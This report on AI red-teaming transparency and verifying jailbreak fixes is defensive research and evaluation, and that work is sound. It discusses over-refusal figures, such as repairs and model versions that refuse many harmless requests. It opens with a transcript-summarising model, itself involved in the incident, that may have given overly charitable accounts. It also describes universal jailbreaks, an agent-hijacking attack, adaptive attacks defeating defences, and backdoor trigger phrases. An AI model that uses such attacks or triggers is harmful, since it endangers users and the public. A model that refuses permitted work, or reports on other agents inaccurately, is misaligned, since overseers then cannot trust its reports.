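GPT-5.6 Sol, which read the transcripts for the investigators, was also one of the models involved in the incident and made up about 5% of the agents. The investigators noticed that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, so its summaries may have been too charitable. They did not catch it lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed if it had. Even so, they considered the investigation impossible in the time available without AI help, which seems right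 given the volume of material.

The investigators had something close to full logs, but the public received only sample transcripts. The investigators' private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed Wijk and colleagues to publish only 30 verbatim, to protect its intellectual property. They paraphrased some of the others and marked them as paraphrases.

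Given the redaction statement at the top of the report, a reader can assume that unmarked passages have no important gaps, at least in the investigators' opinion. The statement does not cover material that they considered unimportant but another expert might consider important. It also cannot cover questions outside the agreed scope, such as whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how the behaviour arose in training and whether the company's planned repairs would work.

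The investigation still compares well with most published red-team results because its readers know how many transcripts there were, how OpenAI selected them, what was missing and who read them. They can choose to trust the count of agents, which the investigators checked against two sources, more than an AI model's summary of one agent's motives.

### Reasons to withhold data and ways to release more

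Developers have good reasons to keep some raw data private, but few of these reasons cover an entire record.

The risk of misuse applies mainly to working attacks. In the invented exercise, the developer could publish the counts and the method immediately and release the eight successful prompts after fixing the fault. That could take a long time if there is no known fix. But secrecy is not always necessary, even for large collections of attacks, since Anthropic once published the full set from one of its exercises.

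A developer that delays the release of its test logs could alter them in the meantime. It can rule this out by publishing a cryptographic hash of the logs on the day of the test. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and any change to the file would change the code. When the developer releases the logs, anyone can recalculate the hash and compare it with the published one. A match proves that the logs have not changed since the hash was published, but not that they were complete.

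Records of real use may contain customers' medical questions or business plans, so privacy is a strong reason to protect them. That reason is much weaker for a commissioned red-team test, because testers invent most of the prompts and can agree in advance to publication. Removing names and other personal details from the test data would usually be enough to protect privacy.

Trade secrets are harder to separate from the evidence. A rival might use long extracts of a model's reasoning to train its own model, which would help explain why OpenAI limited them. A trusted intermediary can help, as METR did when it reviewed Anthropic's sabotage reports in 2025 and 2026. But the public then has to rely on one organisation's judgement, and on that organisation having had enough time and access to form it.

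Developers also worry that publishing a test will spoil it. Once prompts are on the internet, they may end up in the training data of the next model, which could learn to refuse those prompts without becoming safer. METR's 2025 review ends with a canary string, a unique sequence of characters that marks a document to be kept out of training data. This works only if developers search for the string and remove the document. Since no company in the transparency index adequately disclosed the overlap between its training data and its tests, outsiders cannot tell how often developers do so.

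A better protection is for the testers to publish 10 of the 20 prompts, chosen at random, and keep the other 10 secret. If a later model resisted all the published prompts but failed on many of the secret ones, it would probably have memorized the published prompts.

Developers could also let approved researchers study full logs in a secure setting, as national statistics offices do with confidential census records. Several groups could then examine the same data and disagree in public, which is an advantage over a single intermediary. Someone other than the developer would need to approve the researchers, for the reasons Longpre and colleagues gave when they proposed a safe harbour. The arrangement would also need money, since even with $400,000 of computing credits the Hugging Face investigators could not get a reliable reading of every transcript.

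Outsiders could check many claims, however, with only a random sample of the data. Suppose a developer reports the 5% rate from the invented exercise, and an outsider wants to know whether the testers missed any forbidden answers in the 190 attempts they marked as failures. The outsider reads the transcripts of 40 of those attempts, chosen at random. If the testers had missed 13 or more forbidden answers, enough to raise the true rate to at least 11.5%, the sample would include at least one of them about 96% of the time. One person could read 40 short transcripts in an afternoon and report the result without publishing any prompts. The check works only if the outsider, not the developer, chooses the sample and has the complete list of attempts to choose from.

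## Whether a fault reported as fixed has been fixed

An outsider can use a random sample of transcripts to check what testers found, but not what the developer did about it. A test ends when the testers hand over their findings, and nobody can confirm a fix until someone has attacked the changed system again. That retest may happen weeks later, on another version and with other people, or may not happen at all.

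The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that took six hours to develop and worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, The Decoder reports. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, and the final version may well have stopped the attack. But a configuration issue prevented the institute from verifying that version, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

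### From a finding to a verified fix

Suppose the developer of the chatbot in the invented exercise receives the testers' report: 10 forbidden answers in 200 attempts, spread over 8 of 20 prompts. Turning that report into a verified fix takes seven steps:

1. Staff triage the report. They reproduce the fault, judge how serious it is and decide whether to repair it.
2. Engineers make a mitigation by retraining the model, changing a filter or altering the product around the model.
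3. Testers repeat the original attack, with all 20 prompts and many tries of each.
4. They try close variants, such as the same requests in other words, languages and formats.
5. They look for new faults, especially harmless requests that the chatbot now refuses.
6. They repeat the attacks on the version that customers use.
7. Someone runs the same tests again after each later change to the model or its safeguards.

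A company can announce a fix as soon as its engineers finish the mitigation, and it may believe the fault is fixed, but only the later steps can show whether it is.

Developers leave some faults unfixed on purpose because they give priority to others. In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI explains that in cybersecurity it concentrates on universal jailbreaks more than on those that work for a single task. A serious cyberattack takes dozens or hundreds of turns, so a criminal who needed a new jailbreak for every turn would make slow progress. This priority is sensible, but unless the developer lists the faults it has decided to leave, readers cannot tell them apart from faults it tried and failed to fix.

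Mitigations also differ in how much they can cover. From May 2025 UK AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse and sent the company more than a dozen detailed reports. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), some led to engineering changes in the product, some to changes in policy enforcement, and some to more training for its classifiers, the AI filters that look for dangerous content. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the company patched some weaknesses individually. But when government testers found a universal jailbreak that disguised harmful exchanges, Anthropic rebuilt part of its safeguards to deal with the whole class of attack. The rebuilt safeguard probably had a better chance of stopping variants, though only a test with variants could confirm that.

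A repeated attack can also fail for reasons unrelated to the repair. *P2Patch* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet et al., 2026), a study of repairs to ordinary software, therefore allows three results: the attack works, the repair blocks it, or the test is inconclusive. It does not count an attack as blocked if the test program crashes or runs out of time. AI testers need the same rule. An attack that fails because the developer has suspended the tester's account, for example, is no evidence that the fault is gone.

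### Why a software patch is easier to check

Software patches often leave part of a flaw unfixed, even though a reviewer can read the changed lines of code, work out which inputs they affect and rerun the old attack, which usually gives the same result every time.

Iranmanesh and colleagues give the example of plexus-utils, a library that unpacks archives. A malicious archive could make it write files outside the folder the user had chosen. In 2016 the project added a check that each file's path began with the name of that folder. This stopped the reported attack, but an archive could still write files to a neighbouring folder whose name began with the same characters. The project fixed this more than nine years later.

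To measure how common such gaps are, Iranmanesh and colleagues tested two AI agents on 101 known flaws in C, C++ and Java programs. One agent wrote a patch and the other attacked the patched program. In 41% of runs, the attacker found a different working exploit for the same flaw after the patch had blocked the original one. The official fixes had gaps too. The researchers confirmed 14 that the projects later closed, one of them nine and a half years after the first fix.

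These failures happened even though reviewers could read the code. In a language model, no line of code contains the fault, and engineers who retrain the model cannot tell from its weights whether the fix covers the dangerous request however it is phrased or only the wording in the testers' report.

*Patcher*, a 2026 study of models with hidden triggers, describes an extreme case. Someone who tampers with a model's training can plant a secret phrase that makes the model drop its safety rules on any subject. A user may report one bad answer without knowing that the phrase caused it. *Patcher* warns that the developer can correct the answer to that prompt while the phrase still works everywhere else.

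### How far a repair spreads

Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) made the closest direct measurement of this problem in *PatchBench*. They collected 400 cases in which one of eight open models had given a usable answer to a harmful request, and checked each by hand. They then tried four methods of activation steering on four of the smaller models. Activation steering adjusts a model's internal signals while it runs to make it refuse.

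For each harmful prompt, the researchers generated 19 harmful variants by paraphrasing it, translating it, or changing its spelling, punctuation or capitals. They also wrote 10 harmless prompts that resembled it. Half kept its structure but asked for something innocent, and half used its alarming words in an innocent question.

Before the repairs, the models already refused between 18.2% and 40.1% of the harmful prompts and variants, because a small change of wording can be enough to make a model refuse. After the repairs, they refused between 58.5% and 95.6%, depending on the model and the method. A tester who tries variants only after a repair may therefore credit the repair with refusals that would have happened anyway.

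The table shows four of the 16 combinations. The last column gives scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Method and model | Harmful requests refused, before and after | Harmless neighbours not refused, before and after | MMLU score, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaSteer on Qwen 3B | 40.1%, 92.5% | 98.6%, 94.2% | 66.5%, 61.6% |
| CAST on Llama 8B | 31.2%, 81.5% | 97.1%, 70.8% | 68.3%, 68.2% |
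| AdaSteer on Gemma 4B | 18.2%, 87.6% | 98.8%, 86.7% | 58.4%, 54.4% |
| AST on Gemma 4B | 18.2%, 87.1% | 98.8%, 28.4% | 58.4%, 41.2% |

The two repairs to Gemma stopped almost the same share of harmful requests, but with AST the model also refused more than 70% of similar harmless requests. A developer that published only the results for harmful requests would make the two repairs look equally good. General tests can also miss this damage. With CAST, Llama's score on general tests barely changed, although it refused about 29% of similar harmless requests instead of 3%.

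These percentages do not predict how well OpenAI's or Anthropic's repairs work, because commercial developers mostly describe fixing faults through retraining and filtering, and their models are far larger. They do show that repeating the original prompt is a poor substitute for testing with variants and harmless requests.

*Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) reports much better results, with a small add-on to a model reducing the success rate of three known jailbreak methods to 0%. The add-on's developers ran this test themselves. The jailbreak methods existed before the add-on, so the test doesn't show how it would perform against an attacker who had studied it.

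### What 50 clean attempts can prove

Suppose the developer retrains the chatbot, makes 50 attempts with the same prompts and gets no forbidden answer. It then reports that the attack success rate has fallen from 5% to 0%.

If the fault's true rate is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of n clean attempts in a row is (1 − p)^n. At the old rate of 5%, 50 clean attempts in a row would happen about 7.7% of the time (0.95^50). So even if the retraining did nothing, about one such test in 13 would look like a complete success.

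The usual way to express this uncertainty is a 95% upper bound, the highest rate not ruled out at 95% confidence. Setting the chance of a clean run of n attempts, (1 − p)^n, to 0.05 and solving for p gives a bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For 50 attempts, this is about 5.8%, so a clean run does not rule out the original 5% rate.

| Clean attempts | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Chance of this result if the old 5% rate still holds |
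|---|---|---|
| 8 | 31% | 66% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 7.7% |
| 59 | just under 5% | 4.8% |
| 299 | just under 1% | less than one in a million |

Eight prompts worked in the original test, so an engineer checking the fix might try each of them just once more, see eight refusals and close the report. The row for eight attempts shows that this would happen two times in three even if nothing had been repaired.

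Another flaw in the shortcut is that the 12 prompts that "failed" may be just as dangerous as the eight that "worked". If all 20 worked on 5% of attempts, trying each one 10 times would, on average, leave 12 prompts with no success, about six with one, and one or two with two. The testers in the invented example got 12, six and two. The repeat test therefore needs to include all 20 prompts.

The bound should be lower when an attacker can try more often. At a true success rate of 1%, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success. That hardly matters if the result is a rude joke, but if it is instructions that could help someone make a weapon, even 299 test attempts without a success might be too few.

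The calculation assumes that attempts are independent, and repeated tries of one prompt usually are not. If a tester sets the model to give its most likely answer every time, as Canesse and colleagues did, 10 tries of the same prompt give the same answer 10 times. If the 50 attempts were 10 tries each of five prompts, the tester would then have only five observations, and the upper bound would be 45%. Adding prompts therefore helps more than repeating them, and a developer needs to report both the number of prompts and the number of tries per prompt.

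A developer that tries several repairs can also get a clean test by chance. Suppose a fault appears in 5% of attempts, and the developer makes five useless changes, testing each with 50 attempts. The chance that at least one test comes out clean is about 33%. If the developer publishes only that test, readers will see a successful repair. To judge the result, they need to know how many earlier versions failed.

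Even a perfect result applies only to what the testers sampled. After 299 attempts without a failure using the 20 original prompts, the true failure rate for those prompts is probably below 1%. The failure rate for the same requests in Spanish could still be 40%, and more attempts in English would not reveal that.

Checking a fix also requires scoring the model's responses. Canesse and colleagues used an automatic classifier and compared it with human judges on 202 responses. It labelled four of the 124 real answers as refusals and 11 of the 78 real refusals as answers. If it mislabelled refusals at that rate, a perfectly repaired model tested 299 times would produce about 42 false alarms, which a person would have to read.

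### Do repairs survive a new attack?

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks or prompt injection (instructions hidden in text that a model reads). Most of the defences' inventors had reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues ran much harder tests using adaptive attacks, in which the attacker studies the particular defence and adjusts the attack after seeing the results. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences.

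The defences worked in different ways, and few did much better than the rest:

- Two that rearranged or marked the text given to the model let through as few as 1% of a fixed set of attacks, but more than 95% of adaptive ones.
- One that trained the model on examples of attacks went from 2% to 96%.
- Of four filters that screened text for attacks, three failed more than 90% of the time. The fourth failed 71% of the time.

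Nasr and colleagues also ran an online contest with more than 500 participants. On selected defences and tasks, an automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human contestants collectively succeeded every time.

Nasr and colleagues conclude that a test cannot prove a defence robust. At most, a serious attempt to break it can "fail to prove that the defense is broken". The strength of the evidence for a repair therefore depends on how hard the testers tried to break it. Repeating the old prompts tests the repair only against a fixed set of attacks, and most of the 12 defences had passed tests of that kind.

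The 90% figure may not hold for developers' repairs, because Nasr and colleagues tested general defences, not fixes for particular reported faults. They also gave their attackers plenty of computing power and, in some tests, the filter's confidence scores. A criminal may have neither, and may lose their account after a few dozen suspicious requests. Still, Nasr and colleagues found that combining several filters did not solve the problem, so developers cannot assume that several weak protections add up to a strong one.

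### What government testers found in 2025 and 2026

Government institutes' work with OpenAI and Anthropic gives some evidence on repairs to real products. In July 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that can use websites for its user, and found two flaws in the software around the model. The flaws seemed useless to an attacker at first, but CAISI combined them with an attack on the model itself. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker take over the agent's session and impersonate the user on other sites. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws within one business day.

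Such a fix would be easy to verify by repeating the attack, because one that works half the time has only a 3% chance of failing five times in a row. But OpenAI does not say whether CAISI tried the attack again, or whether anyone looked for variants.

UK AISI repeated its tests in its work on biological misuse. The institute attacked prototypes, OpenAI strengthened them, and the institute attacked again. The teams met about once a week until after GPT-5's release in August. OpenAI gave the institute unusual help: it provided versions of the model without some of its guardrails, shared the reasoning of its monitoring models, and switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts.

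According to OpenAI, the institute thought the company's safeguards became substantially stronger. By the end, finding a universal attack took sophisticated techniques and set off many alerts, so OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before the attack was ready. This is the best evidence here that repairs can make an attack much harder, though they did not make one impossible.

A year later UK AISI was still finding universal jailbreaks, this time for cyberattacks. Penligent, a security vendor with a commercial interest in the subject, summarises OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 as saying that the institute found them in every round of testing before the launch, some within hours. OpenAI reproduced and mitigated the specific attacks, so it could truthfully report that it had dealt with every jailbreak in the institute's reports, but the institute expected further red teaming to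 find similar ones.

Anthropic's account of its work with the two institutes is less informative about results. It lists five kinds of weakness and the improvements that followed, but gives no figures for how often any attack worked before or after those improvements. The company continued to give the institutes its latest safeguards, so they could test the repairs. On the fifth weakness, a jailbreak that an automated system had refined, Anthropic did say that it was still using the finding to improve its safeguards.

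The governments' announcements do not independently assess these repairs, although public bodies helped to find the faults. NIST, the US standards institute that houses CAISI, described the collaboration in a short notice and referred readers to the companies' posts for the improvements. UK AISI did the same, so the public account of the repairs is the one the companies wrote.

### The version that people use

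A fix may work in one part of a product but be missing from another. In January 2026, after widespread criticism, Elon Musk's company xAI announced that its chatbot Grok would no longer create sexualised images of real people. Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) quotes the company's statement. It referred to measures affecting "the Grok account" on the social network X, but people could also use Grok as a separate chatbot.

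Nine reporters then tested Grok for Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026). Grok still produced sexualized images, even when the reporters told it that the people in the pictures had not consented. A version of the story in LexisNexis, *Elon Musk’s Grok still produces sexualised images at times*, adds that Grok's public account on X no longer produced as many. The curbs therefore appear to have reduced the problem where xAI had promised to reduce it, but the fault remained in the chatbot.

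*New Tests Find Musk's Grok Still Generates Non‑Consensual Sexualized Images*, from the news aggregator Particle, reports that Grok complied with 45 of 55 prompts (82%) in the first round and 29 of 43 (67%) in a later one. Systems from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused comparable requests. Chance alone would produce a drop in Grok's rate at least that large, or an equally large rise, about one time in 10. The counts are therefore clear evidence that the fault persisted, but only weak evidence that it had become less common.

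Reuters' test was better evidence about the fix than general figures on what people do with Grok. *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (Desmarais, 2026) reports that an overwhelming majority of the user-generated content a think tank analysed in mid-January showed nudity or sexual activity. That figure alone does not show how many of the images depicted real people without their consent, which was the fault xAI had promised to fix.

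The problem is harder with models that anyone can download. OpenAI acknowledges in the document it published with its gpt-oss models that it cannot add mitigations or revoke access after release. If someone finds a fault, the company can publish a corrected model, but people can keep the faulty one. For these models, testers have to confirm a repair before release.

Fixes can also be lost when a developer trains the next model. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 gives an example involving biology questions. The table shows the share of severe requests that got a safe response and the share of harmless requests that the model did not refuse.

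| Model | Severe requests handled safely | Harmless requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 90.0% | 84.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.1% | 69.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 95.8% | 91.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.3% | 98.9% |

GPT-5.4 was safer than GPT-5.2, but it refused about 30% of harmless questions, double the earlier share. GPT-5.6 Sol refused almost no harmless questions but gave slightly more unsafe answers than GPT-5.5. OpenAI calls this a slight safety regression and deserves credit for publishing an unfavourable result. The figures cover only the model's responses, and separate monitors may catch unsafe answers. Someone who had verified a fix on GPT-5.5 would have had to test it again on GPT-5.6.

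### Who should check a repair?

The fullest public account of how a developer responded to outside advice covers the experiments OpenAI ran before releasing gpt-oss. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations. OpenAI counted nine as adopted, but METR's table adds up to eight, perhaps because METR considered one only partly addressed. OpenAI adopted five of seven recommendations on drawing out the model's full abilities, two of six on additional tests and one of three requests for other information.

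METR had marked six of the 17 recommendations as urgent, and it judged that OpenAI had carried out five of those six. The sixth was to have clear criteria for deciding when a model has dangerous abilities. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but it did not share them.

Only one recommendation proposed a mitigation. METR gave it low priority, and OpenAI did not adopt it. OpenAI's final guidelines for the review covered tests, not mitigations, and accepted only advice that the company could carry out within 14 business days. METR judged the follow-up by reading OpenAI's published paper and explanations and did not rerun the experiments.

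The original testers are well placed to check a repair. They know what they did, so they can repeat it quickly and notice whether the system now behaves differently or just returns a different error. OpenAI's preliminary agreement for METR to test its monitoring system again follows this approach. But testers tend to look where they looked before, and the developer may have built the repair around their report.

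A second team would bring new ideas if it differs from the first. *Security practices in AI development* (2025) cautions that repeating a red-team exercise may not widen its coverage if the organiser assembles the team the same way. Five more English-speaking security experts might miss the same Spanish prompts as the first five. The second team should also write its variants without showing them to the engineers. Iranmanesh and colleagues had a similar rule. They used attacks discovered during the repair to guide the next patch, but scored the final patch on attacks that the repairing agent had never seen.

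That separation matters more as AI systems take over the checking. Codex Security is an OpenAI product that looks for flaws in software. CyberMaterial reports that people had marked about 70,000 of its findings as fixed, while AI systems alone had judged more than 500,000 to be resolved, at least seven times as many. The figures come from the vendor, concern ordinary software, and do not show how many of the flaws an attacker could still exploit.

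Unlike either team, a regulator could require a repeat test, see the result even when the developer would rather not publish it, and delay a release. CAISI and UK AISI have the necessary skills, but they work with developers by voluntary agreement. A regulator could have its own experts attack a random sample of the faults that a developer had reported as fixed, rather than test every repair. Because the developer would not know which repairs the regulator would choose, it would have a reason to verify them all.

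The most practical arrangement would probably have the original testers repeat their attack, a different team try variants and harmless requests, and a regulator check a sample of the most serious cases.

### Cost, delay and shared responsibility

Developers can object that all this would cost too much. The human work would cost more than the attacks themselves, which can be largely automated. Canesse and colleagues had a language model write the 29 neighbours for each of their prompts, and a developer could generate 580 for the 20 invented prompts in the same way. Trying all 600 prompts ten times would take 6,000 attempts, which a computer can run unattended. People would still have to read doubtful answers and invent attacks that no program would generate. OpenAI says it spent more than 5,000 hours testing its biological safeguards over three campaigns. A company with that budget can afford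 repeat tests for serious faults, but a small company may have to limit them to the worst few.

The objection that verification causes delay is stronger when people are already using the product. If an attacker can take over users' accounts, the developer should fix the fault that day without waiting for a second team, and describe it as "mitigated, not yet verified" until someone has tested the repair. The objection is much weaker before a release, and weakest for open models, because the developer can't repair copies that people have already downloaded.

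The most difficult objection is that a tester who suggests a repair and later checks it is judging their own idea. UK AISI's experts worked directly with OpenAI's technical staff, so when the institute says the safeguards improved, it is partly assessing a joint effort. If the repair then fails, the developer can deflect responsibility by saying that a government body helped design it.

Keeping testers away from engineers would remove this conflict but lose much of the benefit. The weekly meetings helped OpenAI understand the faults, and knowledge of the design helped the institute find more of them. Majumdar and colleagues also want the red team to work closely with a "blue team" of defenders throughout a system's life. Separating only the final check would be enough. Testers could explain a fault, suggest repairs and try early versions, but people who had no part in designing the repair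 would decide whether the finished version passed. The developer would still decide what to release.

### What a published fix record should contain

Some tools already produce half of the record. The platform in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) turns each successful attack into a finding with a severity level, a score, the prompt and response, details of the attack method and a link to the full conversation. To describe a repair, the record would also need the later tests. This is how an entry for the invented chatbot might look, with invented results:

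| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Fault and severity | Answers requests that the policy forbids; high |
| First test | Spring version; 10 of 200 attempts and 8 of 20 prompts succeeded |
| Change | Retrained model and new filter; two earlier repairs failed their tests |
| Original attack repeated | 0 of 300 attempts: 20 prompts, 15 tries each |
| Close variants | 6 of 400 attempts succeeded, all in languages other than English |
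| Harmless requests refused | 12 of 200, up from 4 of 200 |
| Version in use | Confirmed in the app; not tested through the programming interface |
| Testers | Original team for the repeat; a second team, which the developer paid, for the variants |
| Status | Reduced, not fixed |
| Next check | Before the next model's release |

A press release based only on the fourth row could say that the attack no longer worked. A customer who serves Spanish speakers or uses the programming interface would know to be careful after reading the whole record.

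The record contains no working prompts and gives few details of how the filter works, so it would be of limited use to a criminal. The developer could leave out which languages the filter still fails in until it has fixed them, as long as it says that there are some. The record should also list faults the developer has decided not to fix, with the reason, and tests that nobody could complete. For GPT-5.5, the entry for the version in use would have been "not confirmed", with the date the institute planned to try again.
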